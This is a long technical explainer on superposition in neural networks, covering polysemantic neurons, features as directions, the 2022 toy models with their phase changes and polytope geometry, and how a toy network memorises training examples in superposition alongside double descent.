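# Superposition and memorisation in neural networks, and why the internal representations of language models are hard to read and control

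## Why single neurons could not be read: the puzzle up to 2022

In superposition, a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The dimensions are the separate numbers that make up the layer's output. When there are more features than dimensions, features have to share dimensions, so a single number rises and falls with several unrelated properties. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this in small trained networks in 2022. A few months later, they found that networks of the same kind can store memorised training examples in the same way.

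The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a trained network's internal numbers how it produces its outputs. Part of the interest is practical. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that being able to list every feature in a model would be a promising tool for showing that the model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate. Such a list needs a unit to count, and researchers already had reason to doubt that the obvious unit, the single neuron, would work.

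### From a token to an activation vector

Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Each list then goes through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer computes an update from the lists at this and earlier positions, which brings in information from earlier in the text. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then computes another update from the token's own list alone. The block adds both updates to the list. After the last block, the model turns the result into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), also from Anthropic, describes transformers this way and calls the running list the residual stream.

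An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output, the smallest thing in the network that anyone can read directly. Many researchers use the word only for coordinates inside the MLP, because a simple nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, applies this function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. One such function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

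Because the nonlinear function in the MLP acts on each coordinate separately, these coordinates form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. A vector that passes only between linear steps, such as a word embedding, has no such basis. An engineer could multiply it by any invertible matrix *M*, build *M*⁻¹ into the following weights, and get a network with identical outputs but entirely different coordinates. Making the same change across the nonlinear function would generally alter the outputs. The MLP was therefore the most likely place in a transformer for single numbers to line up with recognisable properties.

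### What the neurons responded to

In image models, many neurons did correspond to a single recognisable feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and described neurons that each respond to curves at one orientation, with other neurons covering the remaining orientations. Several tests supported this description. The neurons responded as expected to artificially drawn curves, and rotating an image gradually moved the response from one neuron to the next. When the researchers set weights by hand to detect curves in the same way, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

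The same network also contains a neuron, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron strongly, to check whether these things share a visual trait that people overlook. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle common element. The researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

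Their most telling example is a clean car neuron in one layer of InceptionV1, which detects wheels at the bottom of its input region and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network's learned weights therefore mixed cars and dogs after an earlier layer had separated them. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same spot in a picture, so a later layer can usually distinguish them.

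Polysemantic neurons make a network's wiring very hard to follow. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine individually.

Single neurons in language models looked even harder to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. In a blinded experiment reported in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a person looking briefly at an MLP neuron in an ordinary transformer could form a clear hypothesis about it in about 35% of cases. The other 65% need not all be polysemantic, since a quick look also misses neurons with one obscure meaning. But the researchers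 reported very little progress on the first MLP layer of any model, despite significant effort.

Larger models show the pattern too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested more than 100 features in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and reported that many neurons in the early layers each fire on a large number of unrelated short word sequences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), highlights two further results from that study. The sum of three such neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from the other word pairs in the data, although no single neuron did so cleanly. Middle layers have cleaner neurons, such as those for French text, but these seem to matter less as models grow. Switching off one French neuron raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model of 70 million parameters and by only 0.2% in the largest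 model.

### Features as directions

If three neurons together can represent something that one neuron alone cannot, the natural unit is a combination of neurons. Geometrically, a weighted combination of neurons is a direction in the space of activation vectors, and a single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis. The best-known evidence that directions can carry meaning came from word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

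Elhage and colleagues, in the toy-model paper, turn this into a formula. Give each feature *i* a direction **w**ᵢ and let *f*ᵢ be how strongly the feature is present. The activation vector is then the sum

**h** = *f*₁**w**₁ + *f*₂**w**₂ + *f*₃**w**₃ + …

Each feature may be a complicated function of the text, but the activation vector is a plain sum of the features' directions, each weighted by its feature's strength.

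A feature's strength can be read back with an inner product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. If every direction has length 1, the inner product of **h** with **w**₁ equals *f*₁ plus, for every other active feature, its strength times the inner product of its direction with **w**₁. These extra terms are zero when the directions are perpendicular, so the reading is exact. Overlapping directions leave an error, called interference.

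The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store features in this way. People use the name for both the weak claim that some concepts are directions and the strong claim that all of them are, and they do not always say which they mean.

One test could have produced strong evidence against the hypothesis. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues had trained a transformer on random legal games of Othello and shown that a small nonlinear network could recover the board position from its activations, while a linear readout could not. This seemed to contradict the hypothesis, but Chris Olah suggested that a different choice of features might still be linear. Neel Nanda, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, reports that Olah was right. The model played both sides, and its activations encoded each square as "mine" or "the opponent's" instead of black or white.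 A linear readout could recover these features, and shifting the activations along the directions it found made the model play legal moves for the altered board.

This is decent support for the weak claim. It also shows why the strong claim is hard to test, because a failed linear readout can always mean the researcher picked the wrong features. The best candidates for a counterexample are circular representations. Shi and colleagues review work by Engels and colleagues on language models that arrange the days of the week, and the months, around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. Swapping in another activation within that plane changed the models' answers on two templated tasks, so the models do use the plane. But several correlated one-dimensional features compressed into one layer can also produce a circle, so the interpretation is contested and the strong claim is still open in 2026.

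### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons. Superposition is one explanation of it, and a simple example shows that it is not the only one.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "French" with the direction (1, 0) and "computer code" with the direction (0, 1). Each neuron then carries one feature and is easy to read. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, they become roughly (0.71, 0.71) for French and (−0.71, 0.71) for code. The first neuron now rises for French and falls for code, while the second rises for both. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the directions are still perpendicular, so inner products still separate the features. A French text without code gives the vector (0.71, 0.71), whose inner product is 1 with the French direction and 0 with the code direction. Rotating the directions back gives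 each neuron a single feature again. Shi and colleagues use the same rotation to argue that a definition of superposition must refer to directions, not neurons.

A useful computation can require such a rotation. The product *xy* equals (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4, so a layer of ReLU neurons can multiply two numbers by approximating two squares. Its neurons would respond to *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, which are the original axes turned by 45 degrees. Somebody who varied one input at a time would see each neuron respond to both inputs and call it polysemantic, even though the layer has enough neurons to represent the two quantities separately.

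Adding a third feature to the plane, such as "this text is a list" with the direction (0, 1), creates overlap with the other two. An English list without any code now scores 0.71 on both the French and code directions. Rotation cannot remove the overlap, because it preserves the inner products between directions. Such overlap is called superposition if some procedure can still recover the features. Otherwise, the layer has merely lost information.

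These features can be recovered as long as they mostly appear one at a time. If only one is present, the largest of the three readings identifies it. But French and code together add up to (0, 1.41), which is exactly what an unusually strong "list" signal would produce, and no method can tell the two cases apart from the vector alone. The arrangement therefore depends on the features being sparse, meaning absent on most inputs, so that such collisions are rare.

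Real layers also have far more dimensions than a plane. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so a layer can use many more than *n* directions while keeping each overlap small.

### Older work on mixed signals

Mathematicians and neuroscientists had studied this kind of mixing for years before interpretability researchers encountered it. Compressed sensing is the study of when one can recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much smaller number of weighted sums. If at most *k* of *n* entries are non-zero, the number of sums needed grows as *k* log(*n*/*k*). For a million possible features with ten active at once, using natural logarithms, that is about 115 times a constant, far fewer than a million.

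Compressed sensing assumes known weights, but in a trained network nobody knows the feature directions. Sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in neuroscience in the 1990s, starts from the mixed vectors alone and looks for a list of directions such that each vector is a sum of only a few of them.

*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) applied sparse coding to word embeddings. Elhage and colleagues call it the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they know of. A word embedding gives "tie" a single vector, even though the word can mean a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. Suppose someone labelled every occurrence of "tie" in the training text by its sense and trained a separate vector for each sense. Arora and colleagues proved, under a simplified model of how text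 is generated, that the ordinary vector for "tie" is close to a weighted sum of those sense vectors, with weights proportional to how often each sense occurs.

They tested this by merging random pairs of unrelated words into artificial words with two known senses each, then retraining. With 1,000 pairs, the vectors learned by GloVe, a standard embedding method, had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77. For real words, they built sense vectors from dictionary definitions and examples. The word vectors had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.76 with the space those senses span. The law is therefore approximate, but the fit is much better than chance, since a random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the space spanned by three senses.

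A word's senses can't be recovered from its vector alone, because a single vector can be split into a sum of parts in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues got around this by decomposing the whole vocabulary at once, using a shared list of directions and at most five per word. About 2,000 directions worked best in a space of 300 dimensions. For "tie", the method returned one direction near "trousers" and "waistcoat", another near "scoreline" and "goalless", and another near "wires" and "cables". It also mistakenly returned one near "soprano". When choosing four of 20 candidate senses for a word, the method reached 65% precision and 75% recall, about the level of non-native English speakers.

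This was encouraging, but the 2,000 directions were coarser than dictionary senses, and around 100 of them had no recognisable meaning. More importantly, an embedding is a fixed table with one vector for each spelling, so some mixing of senses is unavoidable. It was still unclear whether layers that compute with their features also pack them in this way.

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage et al., June 2022) reported that very little was known about why single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts (polysemanticity), and that the field often treated superposition as the default explanation mainly because it seemed intuitively more compelling than the others. The paper could not fully rule out that some puzzling neurons track a single concept that people fail to recognise, in which case nothing needs separating and researchers have to learn the concept. If the features are merely rotated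 away from the neurons, the right rotation would separate them all. Under superposition, there are more features than neurons, so no choice of axes can separate them all, and the only hope is to find the overlapping directions themselves.

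## The 2022 toy models: how a network stores more features than it has dimensions

Researchers could not check directly whether a real network stores more features than it has dimensions, because they had no list of its features. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues instead trained very small networks on synthetic data in which they had defined every feature themselves, then examined the weights to see whether and how the networks had stored each one.

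### The ReLU output model

Each input is a list **x** of *n* numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. At *S* = 0.9, each feature is absent from 90% of inputs. Each feature also has an importance *I*ᵢ, which sets the weight given to errors on that feature. This imitates how some features help a real network more than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

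The network compresses the *n* numbers into a hidden vector **h** with only *m* dimensions, and then tries to reproduce them:

**h** = *W***x**

**x′** = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction **w**ᵢ of feature *i*, so **h** is the weighted sum of feature directions. The second line computes each *x′*ᵢ by taking the inner product of **h** with **w**ᵢ, adding a bias from **b**, and applying the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error weighted by importance, Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)². The supply of synthetic inputs is unlimited, so memorising particular ones does not help the network.

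After training, the length of **w**ᵢ is close to 1 if the network has stored feature *i* and close to 0 if it has not. The inner products between directions show which features overlap.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. They also trained a linear version without the ReLU. The linear network stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the data were. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones and eventually including them all.

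A network with five features and two dimensions also stores more features as they become sparser. When the features are always present, it stores two of them at right angles. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

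### Why sharing lowers the error

For a linear network, the loss behaves roughly like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − |**w**ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)²

The first term falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second term, the interference, grows as the features' directions overlap. In a linear network, storing more than *m* features raises the second term by at least as much as it lowers the first, so it never lowers the loss.

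The ReLU changes the second term. If only feature *i* is active, with strength 1, the false reading on feature *j* is ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ + *b*ⱼ). When the two directions point away from each other, the inner product is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the overlap causes no error. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, but it lowers the correct readings a little. Most of the remaining error occurs on inputs where several features are active at once, and such inputs become rare as sparsity rises.

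Shi and colleagues give a version of this with two features and one dimension that can be worked out by hand. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and each is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. One option is to store the first feature and always output 0 for the second. The output for the second feature is then wrong by 1 on 5% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.05. (Outputting the average value instead of 0 would only reduce this to 0.0475.)

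The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. The readout uses ReLU(*h*) for the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) for the second. This is exact when at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel to *h* = 0, and both outputs are 0 instead of 1. This happens on 0.05² = 0.25% of inputs and gives a squared error of 1 for each feature, so the average squared error is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005, a tenth of the error from dropping a feature.

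The ReLU is essential here. Each feature has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the ReLU readout has a mean squared error of 0.0025 per feature, so it recovers about 95% of that variance. The best linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in *h* comes from the other feature. A researcher who tests a layer with a linear readout can therefore get a poor score for a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly.

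### The phase change

Elhage and colleagues trained many networks with two features and one hidden dimension to map when a network drops a feature and when it makes the two features share the dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the probability that a feature is present from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

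The model either dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension at the first feature's expense, or stored it opposite the first. These outcomes correspond to the weights *W* = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], and they fill separate regions of the map. The borders between the regions look mostly sharp because each outcome has its own loss curve. Where two curves cross, the best solution switches from one to the other, so a tiny change in the data can make the optimal weights jump. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they found it hopeful because it suggests that a network may have a regime with no superposition.

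The jump is real, but not every transition in this tiny network is abrupt. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the expected loss exactly for the case without biases. He found that in one of the transitions, the best weights change gradually from one arrangement to another. He also found another outcome, in which both features get about the same weight, 0.71, in the same direction. This happens when both are important and frequently present, and the network then cannot tell them apart.

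Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI also reproduced the basic results, some using only the description in an early draft. The Redwood researchers found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. So there is very good evidence that superposition occurs in these networks, but the exact borders between phases depend on the set-up.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

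The next experiment used 400 equally important, equally sparse features and 30 dimensions. The number of stored features stayed at two per dimension over a wide range of sparsity, rather than rising smoothly, because the features had formed opposite pairs.

To find other arrangements, Elhage and colleagues calculated the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself. They call this its feature dimensionality:

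*D*ᵢ = |**w**ᵢ|² / Σⱼ (**ŵ**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)²

Here **ŵ**ᵢ is **w**ᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network has stored feature *i*. The denominator adds up how strongly every feature, including *i* itself, projects onto feature *i*'s direction. A stored feature perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature counts as 0. In an opposite pair, each feature has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each feature's inner product with each of the other two is −1/2, so its dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

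| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Inner products with the other features | Feature dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |

The features of the trained networks clustered at these fractions and at 3/8, which corresponds to an eight-cornered shape called a square antiprism. Of the four shapes in the table, the pentagon fits the most features per dimension, but it is also the only one with positive overlaps. The network therefore needs a negative bias to remove them, and it lengthens the feature directions to compensate for that bias.

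Larger networks arrange features in small shapes, each in its own block of dimensions perpendicular to the others. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair on the axis perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle then has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2, which adds up to three dimensions. Features in different blocks do not interfere, so only the few others in its own block can interfere with a feature.

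Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. The two are related because, if the network stores a fixed number of features at length 1 and has no biases, minimising the loss on inputs with one active feature amounts to spreading points over a sphere. Still, Elhage and colleagues say some of this structure seems "too elegant to be true" and suspect that it is partly a quirk of the toy model.

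The shapes also depend on the features being alike. If one feature in a pentagon is rarer than the others, the other corners move towards its corner and take up some of its space. Once that feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution drops it and stores the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

### What three features in a plane can lose

The triangle shows that this kind of storage can work very well or fail completely. Shi and colleagues use three directions of length 1, set 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength *t*, the inner products with the three directions are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the network recovers all three features exactly. A plane can therefore store three features without error as long as only one is active at a time.

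If two features are active with strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The readout identifies the right features but halves their strengths. A more sophisticated decoder could still recover the correct values from the vector by assuming that at least one feature is absent.

If all three features are active with equal strength, their directions add up to zero. The hidden vector is then the same as for an input with no features, and no decoder can tell the two apart. If the features are all equally stronger, they still cancel and the error is larger. If each feature is present independently on 5% of inputs, all three occur together on one input in 8,000. A network can therefore have a very low average error and still lose all the features in certain rare combinations. Later theoretical work examined how many dimensions a layer needs to avoid such collisions.

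### Computing with shared neurons

So far the networks only had to copy their inputs. A layer in a real network has to compute something new from them, and it was not obvious that this could work with overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks to output the absolute value of every feature, with feature values now ranging from −1 to 1. These networks apply a ReLU in the hidden layer as well, which gives single neurons a special role, and the input and output weights are separate:

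**h** = ReLU(*W*₁**x**)

**y** = ReLU(*W*₂**h** + **b**)

The absolute value of *x* is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so two neurons are enough to compute it for one feature. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution.

The main test had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. When each feature was present on at least 30% of inputs, every neuron responded to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons also responded to others. At 3%, a few neurons each responded to many unimportant features, while the most important features still had their own neurons. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the networks could still usefully approximate the absolute values.

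"Toy Models of Superposition" also shows how two features can share one neuron. In its example, the neuron has an input weight of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B. Its output weights are 1/2 for A and 2 for B. If A is 1 and B is absent, the neuron's value is 2. It adds the correct 1 to A's output, but also a false 4 to B's. If B is −1 and A is absent, the neuron's value is 1/2. It then adds the correct 1 to B's output and only 1/4 to A's.

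Most of the interference therefore runs in one direction, from A to B. A second neuron corrects it by pushing B's output far down whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. This suggests that reading such a network one neuron at a time would be very misleading, because the second neuron exists mainly to correct interference that the first one creates.

Shi and colleagues review later attempts to train networks that compute with shared neurons, which gave more complicated results. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that a fixed part of the network had mixed the features slightly into one another's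 targets. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixing. Under squared error, the network served half of the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes much more heavily, the network spread its errors evenly. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Training can therefore find shared computation, but the loss affects whether it does. Other factors matter too, since the absolute-value networks shared neurons under squared error.

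### Other losses and correlated features

The storage results also depend on the loss. Shi and colleagues describe a related model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022), with independent, mean-zero features and a simpler quadratic loss. In that model, sharing dimensions can help only if the ratio of the average fourth power of a feature's value to the square of its variance is more than three. For a feature that is present with probability *p*, taking the values 1 and −1 with equal chance when present and zero otherwise, this ratio is 1/*p*, so sharing requires *p* to be below one third. Sharing therefore still depends on sparsity under this loss. The geometry changes more, since this model favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms small separate shapes.

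Most of the 2022 experiments used independent features, which is a bigger limitation because words like "December" and "Christmas" often appear together in real text. Elhage and colleagues tested some small cases with correlated features. With enough room, features that always appeared together took perpendicular directions, and features that never appeared together took opposite directions. When there was too little room for perpendicular directions, correlated features lay side by side. If those features were also frequent, the two merged into a single direction for their sum, and the network no longer represented the difference between them.

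In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the ReLU output model but replaced the synthetic features with 10,000 common words from Wikipedia text. Each input records which of these words occur in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. The true features are still known, but their correlations now come from real language.

In these networks, overlap can be useful. "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, so the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", often correctly. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. It produced clusters of related words and arranged the months in a circle. Researchers have found both patterns in language models, and the small, tidy shapes seen in the 2022 toy models don't explain either of them.

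The clusters were distinct when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker when it had 800. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights common in language model training, brought them back. This happens because storing *d* features separately requires squared weights that add up to about *d*. If the network stores only the *m* main patterns in which the features vary together, the squared weights add up to *m*, which is far less than *d* in a narrow layer.

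A smaller experiment shows the switch between the two strategies. Prieto and colleagues used 12 synthetic features whose correlations form a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network reproduced the circle. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension, and the features no longer formed a circle.

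I would therefore be careful about describing interference as random noise, as is common. When a network relies on correlations, its errors follow the associations in its training data and are largest on inputs that break them. The result also fits the usual meaning of superposition only loosely. If 10,000 words varied along only 200 patterns, a layer with 200 dimensions would hold more features than it has dimensions, but only 200 independent quantities. Real text only comes close to this, so the networks still use the ReLU to remove some of the remaining errors.

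### Polysemantic neurons with dimensions to spare

Random starting weights, like rotated features, can produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many dimensions as features, where some neurons became polysemantic even though every feature could have had its own neuron. The starting weights can tie several features to the same neuron by accident, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can keep them there throughout training. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. They established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

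Comparing networks trained from different random starts might help tell the two causes apart. Accidental pairings should change from one network to the next, while superposition should produce more consistent groupings because the correlations between features influence which ones share a dimension.

Some apparent polysemanticity may also come from how people measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a neuron can share a word form even when they seem to involve different concepts. A neuron that detects the word "bank" is active in texts about money and in texts about rivers, and careless measurement would count this as two unrelated features.

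Broad definitions cause similar trouble. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the two classes of a film-review dataset shared more than 60% of these neurons. But both classes are film reviews, so many of the shared neurons may respond to something common to all film reviews.

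### The evidence in trained language models

The simplest argument that language models use superposition compares the number of features with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that language models store information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. There are presumably more such people than a model has neurons. The toy models also pack features this rare together most tightly.

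The toy models also fit several observations about real networks. Toy and real networks both have clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. In the image model InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons increases with depth, as expected if later layers detect rarer things. The first MLP layer of a transformer is very hard to read, perhaps because it has to handle very rare distinctions, such as whether "die" is an English or a German word. In both toy and real networks, a neuron's strongest activations often have one clear meaning while its weaker ones are mixed. This is moderate evidence at best, because researchers knew of these patterns before they built the toy models, and other explanations could account for some of them.

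Overlap is easiest to establish in a language model's output layer, which has a direction for every token in the vocabulary. There are usually far more tokens than dimensions, so these directions have to overlap. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Liu and colleagues (2025), who treat the tokens as features and study their overlap in this layer as part of a theory of how loss falls with model size. Liu and colleagues did not measure the intermediate layers, which people most want to read.

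A direct demonstration for those layers would require a list of more features than dimensions and a decoder that recovers all of them. Labelled neurons are not enough, because one can't tell from the labels how many features a layer stores or whether their directions overlap. The labels can also be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), whose work Shi and colleagues cite, compared the texts that most strongly activate real neurons with those that most strongly activate random directions, and found coherent patterns about as often in both.

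Superposition is still the most plausible explanation for a good part of the polysemanticity in language models, given how many rare things they can recall. But according to Shi and colleagues, writing in September 2026, nobody has measured how much of it in a trained model comes from superposition, how much from rotated features and how much from accidents of training.

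## January 2023: memorisation as training examples stored in superposition

Language models train on a finite amount of text and can reproduce some of it word for word, whereas the toy networks of 2022 had an unlimited supply of inputs. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the ReLU output model on a fixed set of examples to see how a network stores what it memorises.

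A network could memorise text by dedicating one neuron to each sequence of tokens, but it would quickly run out of neurons. Superposition could let it store far more sequences in the same number of neurons, because a feature that stands for a single training example is as sparse as possible, active on that example and no other in the training set. Two such features are never active together during training, so they avoid the interference that usually limits superposition. Henighan and colleagues call them data-point features, as opposed to generalising features, which stand for properties that many examples share.

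### Overfitting and double descent

A model overfits when it fits accidental details of its training examples and so does worse on new data. Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict well. This conflicts with the textbook account, in which a model's test error (its error on new data) first falls and then rises in a U shape as the model gains parameters. Under that account, a model that fits every training example perfectly should predict badly.

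Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed how both can be true. They took 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and fitted weighted sums of random nonlinear functions of the pixels. As they added functions, the test error followed the U shape and peaked at 10,000 functions, where the model could only just fit every training image. At that point, called the interpolation threshold, the model had no predictive ability. With more functions, the test error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent, although *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work by Opper about three decades earlier.

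Their explanation is that a larger model can fit the same data in more ways, including smoother fits with smaller weights, and that training tends to find these. In an example with ten data points, the size of the fitted weights fell from about 695 with 40 functions to about 159 with 4,000.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found double descent in modern image classifiers and in transformers that translate text, and also when they trained a single model for longer. They define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Test error peaks when this number roughly equals the number of training examples. More data therefore moves the peak towards larger models, so some translation models had a higher test loss when trained on 4.5 times as much data. Wrong labels in the training data, known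 as label noise, strengthen the peak, but some models showed a peak without them.

Ordinary linear regression has the same peak, and the cause is easier to see there. Suppose the correct output is the sum of two inputs, and the training examples have inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The correct outputs are 1 and 1.1. If the second output is recorded as 1.2 instead, the only linear rule that fits both examples gives the second input a weight of 2 instead of 1. An error of 0.1 in the output becomes an error of 1 in the weight because the examples differ by only 0.1 in their second input.

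Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) studied this effect, and *Double Descent Demystified*, the ICLR Blogposts version of their work, goes through the algebra. Test error spikes only if the training inputs vary very little in some direction, new inputs vary more in that direction, and even the best available model leaves some error on the training data. Directions with very little variation are most likely when there are about as many examples as dimensions. When Schaeffer and colleagues removed any one of these conditions, the spike shrank or disappeared.

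### The toy network with a limited training set

Henighan and colleagues used 10,000 equally important features. Each is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so an input has about ten active features. They rescaled every input to length 1, which makes the examples easier to memorise. The network compresses each input to two numbers, so its hidden vectors can be drawn on a page, and is trained to reproduce the input from those numbers, as in the 2022 experiments.

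Henighan and colleagues varied the number of training examples, *T*, and trained each network for 50,000 full-batch updates, each computed from the whole training set. They used weight decay, which penalises large weights, and a learning rate that rose at first and then fell gradually to zero. They say that the long training, the full-batch updates and the falling learning rate all seem important, and that getting the result took careful tuning.

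These inputs are also unusually easy to tell apart. Two examples have only about a 1% chance of sharing an active feature (10,000 × 0.001²), so most pairs are exactly perpendicular.

### From polygons of examples to a pentagon of features

When the training set is small, the feature directions look disordered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples form a regular polygon with *T* corners. The network arranges the examples the way the 2022 networks arranged features.

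Henighan and colleagues measured this with the earlier formula for feature dimensionality, replacing the feature directions with the training examples' hidden vectors. When the vectors of *T* examples form a regular polygon, the formula's denominator is *T*/2 times its numerator, so each example has a dimensionality of 2/*T*. The networks trained on small datasets matched this prediction.

A short calculation shows how two numbers can identify so many examples. Suppose the *T* examples are perpendicular and their hidden vectors all have length *r*. Take a feature that occurs only in example *j*, with value *v*. Before the ReLU, the network's reading for this feature is *vr*² + *b* when it receives example *j*, where *b* is the bias. For any other example, it is at most *vr*² cos(2π/*T*) + *b*. A negative bias can therefore bring all the wrong readings down to zero or below, where the ReLU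 removes them. The correct reading then equals *v* exactly if

*r*² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/*T*))

Henighan and colleagues note that, with unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorise any number of perpendicular examples of equal length in this way. But the vectors must become much longer as the polygon gains corners, with *r* rising by this formula from about 1.2 for five examples to 22.5 for 100. In the experiments, the vectors were longest at around 30 examples and shrank rapidly in larger training sets, probably in part because weight decay penalises long vectors.

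With about 5,000 examples or more, the features form the clean shape instead. Five make a pentagon, and the network barely represents the other 9,995. Each of these five has a dimensionality notably lower than the expected 2/5. Henighan and colleagues believe this is because the other features, though each contributes very little, together make up a significant part of the formula's denominator.

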